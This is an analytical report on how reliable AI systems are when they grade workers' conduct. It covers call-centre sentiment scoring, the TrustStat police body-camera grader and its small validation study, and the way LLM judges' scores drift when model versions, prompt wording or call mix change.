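The best recent evidence on how AI grades affect workers' pay comes from Pannini and Benassi, who surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025. Of those in telecoms and finance, 81.3 per cent had their voices constantly recorded, and this typically included sentiment analysis, in which software estimates the emotions expressed in a conversation.

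The researchers also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who said that measures related to sentiment could affect workers' variable pay by up to 40 per cent. Some workers' scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and developers usually assured staff that the software analysed only the technical content of calls, but many representatives suspected that it also reacted to tone or accent and could disadvantage neurodiverse employees. Many managers appeared to have a limited understanding of how the scoring worked.

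In some of the call centres, workers could ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, while in others this was difficult. Where workers could challenge scores more easily and managers could correct them, feelings about the software were less negative.

The 40 per cent is the highest figure union representatives gave in interviews, so it isn't an estimate of what a typical worker loses. The researchers also didn't compare the scores with the calls, so nobody knows how many of the unexplained drops were mistakes. Workers in call centres that allow challenges may feel better because those employers also treat them better in other ways.

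Workers' sense of whether a grade is fair is an imperfect guide to its accuracy. Jebaratnam (2026), in *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough*, summarises a review of nine studies of AI performance evaluation published between 2019 and 2025. More accurate evaluations didn't automatically seem fairer to employees, who cared a lot about whether they could understand and question them. An employer could therefore win acceptance for an inaccurate grader by explaining it well, and can't expect workers to trust an accurate one if they never see how it works.

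Many workers are poorly placed to challenge a wrong grade. In a 2024 survey of its members in telecoms and financial services, CWU found that 79.3 per cent were unaware of new technology at work and of their ability to challenge it. About 95 per cent had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked. If an AI grader draws few complaints, the reason may be that workers don't know they can complain.

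### Nurses and fast-food workers

News stories about AI at work often mix AI grading with older kinds of monitoring, such as timing calls. Both can harm workers, but only some of the complaints in these stories are about an AI misjudging conduct.

The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026) is based on interviews with seven current and former nurses who answered advice calls for Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider. In summer 2024 Kaiser began testing an AI that assessed empathy and tone of voice. Nurses organised a petition against it, and the test ended that November. One nurse said the AI "did not understand our job and would grade us wrong all the time". Debru Carthan, a radiologist on a union committee about AI at Kaiser, worried that such a tool could discriminate against nurses from different cultures.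 Kaiser declined to answer questions about the tool, and there are no published figures on its accuracy.

Most of the other complaints are about time. The nurses said that managers criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes and that call length counted towards monthly scores. Kaiser denied using average call time to assess performance and said that people review and oversee its tools. Scoring nurses on call length doesn't involve judging their tone, but it can still penalise them for the calls they happen to get. Calls with an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more, and one nurse spent over an hour with a suicidal patient while waiting for the police.

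One nurse held back from comforting a woman with a terminal cancer diagnosis for fear of a lower score. So a bad measure of performance can also harm patients, even if every score is calculated correctly.

Fast-food chains provide clearer examples of scores with serious consequences. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move* (Waite, 2026), an investigation by the news organisation Capital & Main published in Fast Company and other outlets, describes a Domino's in Texas that uses an app from Drivosity to score its drivers. The app scores each delivery from 0 to 100 and displays the results on a leaderboard. According to Corrin Kearney, a driver there, managers write up anyone who scores below 85 and eventually lock them out of the system. Kearney said that drivers lose points for braking suddenly to avoid a crash or accelerating to join a highway. Domino's and Drivosity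 did not respond to Capital & Main's requests for comment.

Drivosity advertises its product as AI, but the product scores driving from acceleration, braking, cornering and speed, and doesn't judge what anyone says. The case is still relevant because the app makes the same kind of error. It may measure braking perfectly and still treat a safe decision as bad driving. A driver whose usual route includes a dangerous junction would repeatedly lose points there.

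Burger King's headset assistant is closer to AI grading because it listens for polite words. The company told Fortune (2026) that these words are "one of many signals" that help managers understand service patterns. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objects to scoring friendliness at all. Quoted in EPIC's *Fast Company: How fast-food workers are being ranked and reprimanded with AI*, Tobin-Miyaji called it "sort of pseudoscience" and warned that it could penalise workers for their accents or disabilities.

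*Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Alexandra Mateescu of the research organisation Data & Society, who complained that the companies "basically use their population of workers as guinea pigs". An employer who launches a grader after a small check will discover many of its faults only when they affect staff.

### What employers say in reply

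Employers answer that missed violations also harm people. A customer misled about a fee may lose more money than an agent loses through an undeserved warning, and honest agents lose out if sales bonuses go to colleagues who lie. Supervisors who listen to a small random sample find only a fraction of the violations that an AI would flag.

MaxContact, which sells contact-centre software, surveyed 285 managers and directors at British contact centres regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority. It reports that 54 per cent of the centres had found a compliance breach outside their routine quality sample. The company benefits from this finding, and the survey doesn't show how serious the breaches were or whether an AI would have caught them. Still, samples of a few per cent are likely to miss many breaches.

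The cost rule accounts for this through C2. At a precision of 27 per cent, acting on a flag is justified if missing a violation does at least 2.7 times as much harm as punishing a compliant worker. That could well be true of a mild warning when the customer's savings are at risk. However, an employer can protect customers without punishing anyone. If a supervisor listens to a flagged call and rings the customer to correct a mistake about a fee, a false flag takes up a few minutes and the agent loses nothing. Serious harm to customers is therefore a strong reason to investigate flags, but a much weaker reason to penalise agents before investigating.

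Employers also point out that human grading was never fair. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues describe manual review as inconsistent and subject to the evaluator's biases. Some supervisors are stricter than others, and some have favourites. A bonus may depend on very few calls. If a supervisor hears three and wrongly fails one, the agent's pass rate falls by 33 percentage points, but one wrong fail out of 50 lowers it by only two. For a bonus based on a monthly average, an AI that grades many more calls and makes random errors could easily be fairer than a supervisor who makes mistakes just as often.

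The comparison changes if every flag has its own consequence. Supervisors who wrongly flagged 10 per cent of compliant calls would give each agent a false flag about once every three and a half months, because they hear so few calls. The AI, with the same error rate, gives each agent nearly five false flags a month. An employer who replaces supervisors with an equally accurate AI and leaves its disciplinary rules unchanged will therefore punish far more people for things they didn't do.

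## A police grader validated on ten videos

One of the few published checks of an AI grader comes from American policing. TrustStat, made by Polis Solutions, uses body-camera footage to grade how fairly and respectfully officers treat people. The National Institute of Justice, part of the US Department of Justice, paid $836,000 for a project that developed the software and tested it on ten videos. Dolly, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings*, concluded that TrustStat's judgements were equivalent to people's.

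The National Policing Institute, a non-profit research organisation, led the project and carried out the evaluation. Polis built the software, and four of the report's ten authors work for the company.

### What TrustStat grades

TrustStat measures procedural justice, the idea that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if the process was fair. The project divided procedural justice into neutrality, participation (letting people have their say), respect and trust (showing care or concern). The software analyses facial expressions, tone of voice and markers in a transcript, such as greetings, apologies and the number of questions the officer asks. A statistical model then combines these into a score for each of the four parts and an overall score.

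Dolly and colleagues say the most significant complication may be diarisation, or working out who said what. It gets harder with more people or background noise. If the software attributes a bystander's insult to the officer, the officer's score could drop, although the team expects the video and audio to correct many such mistakes. The language software also interprets everyone's speech, including local expressions, as standard American English.

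### Leaving out the hard cases

The Dallas Police Department supplied 100 videos for the test, separate from those used to train the software. The researchers picked ten, aiming for equal numbers of encounters with higher and lower procedural justice. They looked for some officers who were polite and let people explain themselves, and others who interrupted or seemed uninterested.

They excluded traffic stops, violence and use of force, heavy accents, languages other than English, noisy places, poor light and scenes with many people. They preferred daylight, clear voices and visible faces.

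Some of these exclusions protected the people in the footage and the volunteers who would watch it. Good sound and light are reasonable conditions for a first test of whether the software works. But several exclusions removed the conditions in which the developers expected diarisation to be difficult, so the test can't show how well TrustStat works in them. It also provides no evidence about officers or residents with heavy accents.

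A check that leaves out hard encounters can greatly overstate a grader's accuracy. Suppose a grader is right on 95 per cent of easy encounters and 70 per cent of hard ones, and 40 per cent of a department's encounters are hard. A check that uses only easy encounters will measure its accuracy at about 95 per cent, but its accuracy across the department is 85 per cent. Its error rate is therefore 15 per cent, about three times the rate found in the check.

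The extra mistakes would also be spread unevenly among officers. If 80 per cent of a night-shift officer's encounters are hard, 25 per cent of that officer's grades will be wrong. For a day-shift colleague with 10 per cent hard encounters, the share is 7.5 per cent.

*The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (2026) introduces a large set of respect ratings for traffic stops by the Los Angeles police. The raters included people with links to the police, people with experience of the justice system and other residents.

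### From −0.02 to the human range

The human ratings in the Dallas test were much more thorough than those in most spot checks. Sixty-six people rated the videos: 30 community members, 23 university faculty members and graduate students, and 13 police supervisors. They watched each video in full, then watched it again while filling in a questionnaire with 19 statements about the officer's conduct, such as whether the officer let the person speak without interrupting. They rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals could range from 19 to 133.

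With 66 raters, one person's odd opinion hardly affects the average for a video. But extra raters don't make up for the small number of encounters, since all their opinions are about the same ten videos.

TrustStat's overall scores for the ten videos ran from −0.02 to 0.26, so the researchers couldn't compare them directly with totals near 90. They stretched the software's scores to fit between the lower and upper limits of the human scores. If the human scores ran from 70 to 115, for example, the formula would be

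new score = 70 + (old score + 0.02) / 0.28 × 45

The software's lowest score would become 70, its highest 115, and a score halfway between them 92.5. This is a legitimate way to put two scales on one chart, but it would put TrustStat's scores in the human range whatever they measure, just as it would the lengths of the ten videos in minutes.

Rescaling also hides whether a grader is too harsh or too lenient. If an AI gave every encounter 15 points too many, rescaling its scores to the human range would remove the whole error. The AI and human medians can still differ, because a median depends on how the scores are spread between the lowest and the highest, but a large difference is less likely.

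### A test that ignores which video is which

Dolly and colleagues then compared the groups with the Kruskal-Wallis test. The test puts the scores from all groups into one list, ranks them from lowest to highest and compares each group's average rank. With N scores altogether, it calculates

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × the sum over groups of n × (average rank − (N + 1)/2)²

where n is the number of scores in a group. If every group has the same average rank, H is zero. A large H means that some groups tend to score higher than others. The p-value is the chance of an H at least that large if the groups don't really differ, and researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

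The median score was 89.49 for TrustStat and between 90.5 and 93.0 for the three human groups. Neither the overall test nor follow-up tests on pairs of groups found a significant difference. The researchers took this as support for their hypothesis that TrustStat's evaluations would be consistent with people's.

However, pooling the scores discards the information about which score belongs to which video. The following invented example has ten encounters, ordered from the least fair officer to the fairest, and two bad AI graders:

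| Encounter | Human score | AI that is 15 points too generous | AI that reverses the order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 70 | 85 | 115 |
| B | 75 | 90 | 110 |
| C | 80 | 95 | 105 |
| D | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| E | 90 | 105 | 95 |
| F | 95 | 110 | 90 |
| G | 100 | 115 | 85 |
| H | 105 | 120 | 80 |
| I | 110 | 125 | 75 |
| J | 115 | 130 | 70 |
| **Median** | **92.5** | **107.5** | **92.5** |
| **p-value against human scores** | | **0.053** | **1.00** |

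The last AI gives its best score to the worst officer and its worst score to the best one. Its scores differ from the human scores by 25 points on average. But it uses the same ten numbers as the humans, so its average rank is the same, H is zero and the p-value is 1, which is the best possible result on this test.

The generous AI also passes, but narrowly. It is wrong by 15 points on every encounter, but ten encounters are too few for the test to detect this at the usual threshold. If its scores were rescaled to the human range, they would match the human scores perfectly.

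### Why "no significant difference" isn't equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that two groups don't differ and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. With little data, the test usually doesn't reject the assumption, even if it is wrong. A researcher who wanted to find "no significant difference" could therefore improve the odds by collecting fewer videos.

An equivalence test instead assumes that the two graders differ by an amount that matters, and the data have to contradict that. Before looking at the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest average difference that wouldn't matter in practice. If the margin is 10 points, the researcher then runs two tests, each at the 5 per cent level. One has to rule out that the AI scores at least 10 points too low on average, and the other that it scores at least 10 points too high.

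Passing both is the same as having a 90 per cent confidence interval that lies entirely between −10 and +10. The interval is 90 per cent because each test allows a 5 per cent risk at its own end. To calculate it, the researcher subtracts the human score from the AI score for each encounter and works out

average difference ± t × standard deviation of the differences / √(number of encounters)

For ten encounters, t is 1.83. The standard deviation measures how much the difference varies from one encounter to the next. Three invented results show how the two kinds of test can disagree:

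| Encounters | Average difference | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | −2.6 to 6.6 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | −9.6 to 13.6 | No | Not shown |
| 400 | 4 | 20 | 2.4 to 5.6 | Yes | Yes |

The first two results count as "no significant difference", but only the first shows that the averages are close. The third almost certainly reflects a real difference, but one too small to matter.

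Dolly and colleagues didn't report an equivalence test or set a margin. Their result is compatible with TrustStat's average being close to the human average but doesn't establish it.

Even passing an equivalence test on averages would not justify using an AI to grade individual encounters. The reversed AI in the example has an average difference of zero from the humans. With ten encounters, the 90 per cent interval for that difference runs from about −18 to 18, so the AI fails a test with an equivalence margin of 10 points. If the same pattern continued over 100 encounters, the interval would shrink to about −5 to 5 and the AI would pass, even though it still ranked the encounters in reverse order. A researcher also has to check how large the individual differences are and whether the AI and the humans rank the encounters similarly.

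The same problem affects the study's other main finding, that community members, academics and police supervisors rated the videos alike. The abstract of *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* describes "remarkable consistency" between the three groups, again because the test found no significant difference. But Tansill and Tankebe's study of 140 stop-and-search encounters in England found that police and public can judge the same recorded encounter quite differently (summarised in Darwin, 2026, *Research Brief*). That may be because stop and search divides people more than the calls in the Dallas sample, which included a report of stolen licence plates and a hit-and-run.

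### Videos six and seven

The Dallas report's chart of average scores is better evidence for TrustStat than its significance test. The chart shows each group's average score for each video, and Dolly and colleagues describe the groups as consistent on most videos. TrustStat was therefore not behaving like the reversed AI. But the written results give no correlation between TrustStat's scores and the human ones, and ten videos could only have produced a rough estimate. An observed correlation of 0.8 would have had a 95 per cent interval from about 0.34 to 0.95.

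The largest disagreements in the chart were over participation, which TrustStat scored much higher than people did in videos six and seven. In video six, officers respond to an intoxicated person lying on the sidewalk, and in video seven, to a mental health crisis. TrustStat gave video six 17.2, while the three human groups gave averages between 11.3 and 11.5. The questionnaire had three statements on participation, so 17.2 corresponds to an average answer of 5.7, close to "agree" that the officer had let the person take part. The human averages correspond to about 3.8, just below neutral.

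Dolly and colleagues suggest that the software may be more sensitive than people to signs of involvement, or that people discount those signs because of the officer's tone. Another possible explanation is that TrustStat's markers for participation include the number of questions and the word count, and the distressed people in these videos said little or nothing. An officer who asks question after question of someone who can't answer might therefore score very high on participation. The report doesn't test any of these explanations.

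For a police department, this is probably the most useful finding in the study. An officer's manner matters a great deal in encounters with distressed people, and a supervisor who relied on the participation score might praise an officer whom 66 people found unremarkable. The problem did not show up in the comparison of medians, so someone had to look at the videos one by one to find it.

The report acknowledges that the exclusions narrowed the sample, that the raters were volunteers from one city and that nobody asked the people in the videos how the officers had treated them. It recommends testing more complex videos. Its list of limits doesn't mention the rescaling or the difference between a null result and equivalence.

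The caveats became less prominent as the result was publicised. In a notice for a conference session on the study, the National Policing Institute called the work the first validation of software that reviews body-camera footage and wrote that the findings demonstrated TrustStat's "accuracy and reliability". The report itself suggests using such software in early warning systems for troublesome behaviour and says large-scale analysis offers a chance to "truly judge officers on how they interact with the community".

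### The Virginia Beach test

Researchers outside Polis have since tried TrustStat on footage from Virginia Beach. They had already used that footage in a randomised trial of de-escalation training, which teaches officers to calm tense encounters. In *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication*, McLean, Bussey and colleagues (2026) had human coders watch the videos and record specific behaviour. McLean, Rojek and Nix then ran TrustStat on the same footage, without information on which officers had been trained, and published the comparison in *Artificial intelligence in police research*.

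TrustStat rated each clip for respect, calm, tone, clarity and rapport. The human coders had looked for different things, such as whether the officer kept repeating commands. The researchers therefore first checked whether the two sets of measures were related at all:

| What human coders recorded | Correlation with AI score for respect | Calm | Tone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Officer tried to start a conversation | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
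| Officer repeated commands | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Officer showed empathy | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The relationships mostly go in the expected direction, but they are weak. A correlation of −0.38 means that repeated commands account for about 14 per cent of the variation in respect scores (0.38² = 0.14). Several other human-coded measures appeared unrelated to any of TrustStat's scores.

The clarity score rose when officers gave more commands and fell when human coders noticed empathy, so it may reward directness or authority. A department that read "clarity" in its ordinary sense could end up coaching officers to be brusque.

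The correlations could be low even if TrustStat grades respect well. An officer can repeat a command respectfully, so even a perfect respect score would not match the count of repeated commands. The human codes also contain errors. Still, the correlations provide little support for using the score in place of a human judgement of an encounter.

The researchers then asked whether TrustStat would have led them to the same conclusion about the training:

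| Effect of training | Human coders | TrustStat |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts to start a conversation | Yes | No significant effect |
| Fewer repeated commands | Yes | No significant effect |
| More empathy | Marginal | No significant effect |
| More respect | Not measured | Yes |
| More calm | Not measured | Yes |
| Better tone | Not measured | Yes |

The AI analysis and the original both concluded that trained officers communicated better, so the study's abstract is broadly right to say they reached the same conclusion. But no single measure showed a significant effect under both methods, which means TrustStat didn't reproduce the human coders' particular findings.

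Polis also designed the training. Officers may have learned to speak in ways the company's software rewards, which could raise their scores for respect and calm more than it would raise an independent observer's ratings. The researchers could not examine this properly because Polis, citing trade secrets, declined to explain exactly how TrustStat produces its scores. The Dallas report lists many of the factors but not how much each one counts.

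Better communication also didn't reduce the use of force. Nix argues in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* that such training is still worthwhile, but that force is rare and depends on much besides how an officer talks. A high TrustStat score is therefore poor evidence that an officer will use force less often.

### Grading a department and grading an officer

The Virginia Beach result is more encouraging for research on groups than for decisions about individuals. The researchers assigned officers to training at random, so if the software tended to misjudge an accent or a type of call, the errors should have affected both groups about equally.

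A weak score can then still detect a difference, but it takes more data. If training improves officers' conduct by half a standard deviation, and the AI score has a correlation of 0.38 with that conduct, the AI score would rise by about 0.19 standard deviations. Detecting that rise four times out of five would take about 430 encounters in each group, compared with about 63 using a perfect measure. The extra encounters are a small burden if the AI can process thousands of videos.

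Judging a single encounter is much harder. If two sets of scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that they put two randomly chosen encounters in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With r = 0.38, a supervisor who used the score to decide which of two officers had behaved better would be right about 62 per cent of the time. With r = 0.22, the figure is 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

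Averaging many encounters for each officer would help, but not if TrustStat always mis-scores a type of call the officer often handles, such as those involving people in crisis. Neither study compared an officer's average TrustStat score with human judgements of the same officer over many encounters. A department would need that comparison before using the score in an appraisal.

The National Policing Institute, which evaluated TrustStat, now offers a service based on it and so has an interest in its success. The institute announced a partnership with Polis in October 2025, a few months before the Dallas report came out (National Policing Institute, 2025). Its advice about individual officers is cautious, however. In *Measuring What Matters in Police–Community Encounters*, Dolly (2026) presents the service as a tool for learning and coaching and tells police chiefs to state from the start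 that discipline is not the goal.

Knoxville's police department has used the service. *NPI's Rapid Performance Assessment* (National Policing Institute, 2026) covers 6,988 encounters from 2025 and reports that 93 per cent were positive. It warns against using the results to discipline individual officers, or to evaluate their performance without additional context and review.

The 93 per cent figure goes beyond what the Dallas test supports because it depends on where TrustStat sets the line between neutral and positive encounters. The Dallas researchers stretched the software's scores to the human range, which discarded its original neutral point, so they didn't test whether people would draw the line in the same place. In Knoxville, the software converts raw scores from −1 to 1 into percentages, with 50 as neutral. If the Dallas scores used the same raw scale, all ten videos would have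 fallen between 49 and 63 per cent, even though the researchers had looked for officers who behaved badly as well as officers who behaved well.

The Knoxville assessment also reports an average interaction quality of 72 in the West district and 70 in the East and Central districts. Thousands of videos make these averages precise, but nobody assigned officers or calls to the districts at random. The two-point gap could come from how officers behave, from the calls they receive or from the kinds of encounter that the software scores incorrectly.

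## Whether a grader stays accurate after launch

A spot check tests one version of an AI model, with one set of instructions, against one group of people's idea of a good call. The model, the instructions, the people's standards and the calls themselves can all change after launch. The grader's accuracy can then change too, which is called drift, while the employer still quotes the "90 per cent agreement" from the original check. For example, a police department that buys TrustStat next year may get different software from the version that Dolly and colleagues tested in Dallas.

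### When the vendor changes the model

Suppose a call centre pays a bonus to agents who average at least 80 per cent, and the vendor replaces the grader's model over a weekend. On Monday the scores drop, although the agents are talking to customers as they did before.

Hosted models change over time. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT released a few months apart and found that the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had shifted substantially, according to a summary in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026). More recent studies have measured how such changes affect grades.

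Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

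Sonnet gave higher scores after one update and much lower scores after the next. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its average score would have fallen by about three quarters of a standard deviation without any change in the writing. The study also lost a grader halfway through, when the provider reclassified Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and cut off access. An employer that loses its grader this way has to switch to a model it hasn't checked.

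The largest shifts appear in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), in which AI models reviewed papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The share of 183 randomly chosen papers rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, which were released seven months apart. The share fell by 53 points between two Gemini versions. On a smaller sample, five successive versions of Opus favoured accepting 82, 46, 54, 17 and 12 per cent of papers, while human reviewers favoured accepting 31 per cent. OpenAI's models were steadier, favouring between 0 and 29 per cent in every generation.

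Updating the grader changed the ranking of papers less than the share accepted. On 57 papers, the rankings by Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, although the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. An employer who uses grades to find the week's weakest calls would therefore be less affected by such an update than one who pays a bonus for scores above a fixed mark.

Part of the drop came from more thorough criticism. Opus 5.5 typically listed 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another AI model judged that the papers supported more than 80 per cent of each version's criticisms, so the newer version wasn't simply inventing faults. In a call centre, managers could mistake the effect of switching to a more thorough grader for a sudden, sharp decline in service.

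But newer models aren't always harsher. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three pairs of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a few hundred research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than the older one by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model seemed slightly stricter, but the difference could be due to chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93 per cent of the proposals. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so a manager who read a few explanations would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

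If an update raises every score by five points, an employer can subtract five. That kind of adjustment does not help if the new model ranks people differently or gives nearly everyone the same score. Of the proposals in the top 30 per cent, 59 per cent changed with the Mistral update and 37 per cent with the Qwen update, which had looked like a simple shift towards leniency.

None of these studies involved grading workers, and grades on a yes-or-no question about a greeting are probably more stable than overall essay scores. But given the studies' results, it is unsafe to assume that a grader's accuracy figure carries over to its next version.

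### When someone edits the criteria

A manager might change "Did the agent explain the fee correctly?" to "Was the agent's explanation of the fee accurate?" and expect the same grades. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested edits of this kind on 25 AI models. Each model judged the same items under two differently worded versions of an instruction, then repeated the judgments with the wording unchanged so that the researchers could subtract the disagreement that occurs even when nothing changes.

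Rewording reduced agreement by a further 5.7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about facts and by 18.1 points on a rating from 1 to 5. If a call-centre grader behaved like the average model on the yes-or-no question, the manager's edit would change about 570 of the month's 10,000 grades. Subject matter may explain part of the gap between the two tasks, because the rating task, which was about how coherent a summary was, remained the least stable even after the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories.

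In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two equivalent prompts 20 times each, and the majority verdict differed between them in 5 of 20 cases. Repeating a prompt therefore doesn't by itself remove the effect of wording.

Graders can also react too little when the meaning of their criteria changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the criteria for 1,000 health conversations, which should have reversed the grader's verdicts. The verdicts reversed in only 17 per cent of cases for answers from one model and 32 per cent for answers from another. The researchers used a small, old model to write the reversed criteria, which may explain some of the failures. Still, an employer who changes a rule can't assume that the grader applies the new one.

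Some edits to a grader's instructions improve its grading, but the benefit may depend on the model. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added context and sample answers to essay-grading instructions. When the models graded word choice, this raised GPT-4o's rank agreement with human graders from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama 3.1's from 0.55 to 0.51. Both models are old, but the result suggests that criteria an employer has tuned for one model may work less well with its successor.

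Changing the scoring form can also shift a grader's scores. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, the average score for the same essays rose or fell by as much as 0.8 standard deviations, depending on the model.

### What a frozen grader avoids

Defenders of AI grading can reply that an employer can prevent drift by fixing the model version and the criteria. This advice is good but incomplete. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that turning the criteria into a locked specification and then adjusting the scores statistically kept agreement with people fairly stable when the wording or order of the criteria changed.

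Keeping a grader on the same model version is harder when another company runs the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted models, counting the same model separately for each host. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of different first words in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, about one per hosted model every 14 months. None of the 19 models they accessed through OpenAI appeared to change, which supports the defenders' argument. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, two hosting companies replied that they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

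OpenAI also attaches a code to replies, meant to identify the configuration that produced them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) examined 69,600 observations over two months and found that the code wasn't stable for any of six model names, including dated versions. The two results may be compatible, because a provider can change its hardware or software without noticeably changing the answers. Neither study measured whether grades changed.

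An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the same model for years, but its faults will remain too. One of the small models in Tiwari's study nearly always repeated its own scores, yet it rated answers on average 23 points higher than people did. An employer that keeps an old model may also miss improvements. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Qwen and Gemma models were much better than the older ones at separating sound proposals from flawed ones.

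### When the calls change

A grader that never changes can still become less accurate if the calls it grades get harder. Suppose it is right on 95 per cent of booking calls and 75 per cent of fee disputes, and a quarter of calls are disputes. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. If a price rise raises disputes to half of calls, accuracy falls to 85 per cent.

Flags also become less trustworthy as conduct improves and violations become rarer. If training halved the violations in the running example, the share of correct flags would fall from 27 to about 16 per cent, while agreement stayed at 90 per cent. An employer that kept the disciplinary rules it set at launch would then be punishing people on weaker evidence, and couldn't tell this from the agreement figure.

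Sunkavalli's essays are indirect evidence that a grader's errors depend on the material. Compared with human graders, five of 11 models were clearly harsher or more lenient on a set of English essays than on the Brazilian ones. The two sets differed in language, type of essay and scoring scale, so the cause is uncertain. On two of the four English tasks, the models were also relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, while on another the pattern reversed. If a call-centre grader behaved like this, hiring many inexperienced agents could change its average error. None of these studies followed a workplace grader as its mix of calls changed, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

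### When workers learn what earns points

At launch, agents may not know what the grader rewards. Suppose they say "I understand" on 60 of every 100 calls, and the customer feels understood on 54 of those. Agents then learn that the phrase earns an empathy point and use it on 95 calls, but none of the extra 35 customers feel understood. The empathy score rises from 60 to 95 per cent, while the share of points that reflect real empathy falls from 90 to 57 per cent.

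Human rechecks might miss the change. If the form asks whether the agent used an acknowledging phrase, supervisors and the AI will agree that the answer is "yes".

The clearest measurement of such behaviour involves a simpler target, a quota of queries to an AI tool. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a company that required employees to meet such a quota, which some did by making low-value queries. After the company lowered the quota, monthly sales by its sales staff rose by 7 per cent, and employees whose usage had clustered near the old threshold of 200 queries changed their behaviour most. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) similarly describes the "tricks" that warehouse workers use under algorithmic management.

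Neither case involves an AI that grades conduct. The police officers who adjusted their wording for Truleo are a closer example, but their admissions don't show how quickly the scores became unreliable. To measure that, an employer would need to repeatedly compare the grades with something the agents can't produce by reciting a phrase, such as whether customers understood the fee.

### When the human standard moves

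Agreement can fall because the supervisors' standards have changed, even if the AI hasn't. A new quality manager may tell supervisors to be stricter about interruptions, or supervisors may slowly become more tolerant after months of difficult calls. People also revise their standards while grading. Shankar and colleagues saw this happen when people graded AI outputs, and called it "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024).

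Testing organisations have long watched for rater drift, which Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) describe in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test* as a change in how raters interpret and use established criteria. They describe calibration as a way to control it. ETS warns that the answers a rater has just graded can influence the next grade. For example, a supervisor who has just heard one agent shout at a customer may be more lenient with another who sounds bored.

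Human graders drift too, so going back to manual review wouldn't remove the problem. But one supervisor's drift affects only that supervisor's grades, while a model update affects every grade on the same day. Measurements of drift among call-centre supervisors are hard to find, and supervisors may not drift the way trained exam raters do.

Exam programmes often check for drift by regrading old answers and comparing the new scores with the original ones, a method called trend scoring. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) explains that this can produce false alarms, because the result depends on which answers the programme selects.

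Suppose supervisors catch 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flag 10 per cent of compliant calls, and their mistakes are random each time they grade. A manager takes 25 calls that they flagged last year and 25 that they passed, and asks them to grade all 50 again. Most of the original flags were false, so most won't recur. The supervisors will flag only about 11 of the 50 calls, down from 25, and the manager may conclude that they have become more lenient, although their standard hasn't changed.

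Donoghue and Sgammato propose using answers that two people graded at the time. Among answers that got the same first grade, the programme compares the original second grades with the new ones. For example, if a second supervisor also flagged half of the calls that the first supervisor flagged last year, about half of those calls should get a flag now. In their simulations, only this kind of comparison worked reliably. It also applies to comparing people with software, or an old scoring program with its replacement.

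### A control chart for weekly agreement

Since an employer can't prevent every kind of drift, it needs a way to notice when agreement falls. The simplest way is to have people recheck a random sample of new calls each week and plot how often they agree with the AI. Agreement will vary from week to week by chance, so the employer also needs a rule for deciding when a figure is low enough to investigate.

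A control chart, which engineers developed to monitor factory production, supplies the rule. If normal agreement is p and people recheck n calls a week, the usual lower limit is three standard deviations below normal:

lower limit = p − 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With normal agreement of 90 per cent and 20 calls a week, the limit is 0.9 − 3 × √(0.09 / 20), or 69.9 per cent. The chart therefore raises an alarm when the AI and the human graders agree on 13 or fewer of the 20 calls.

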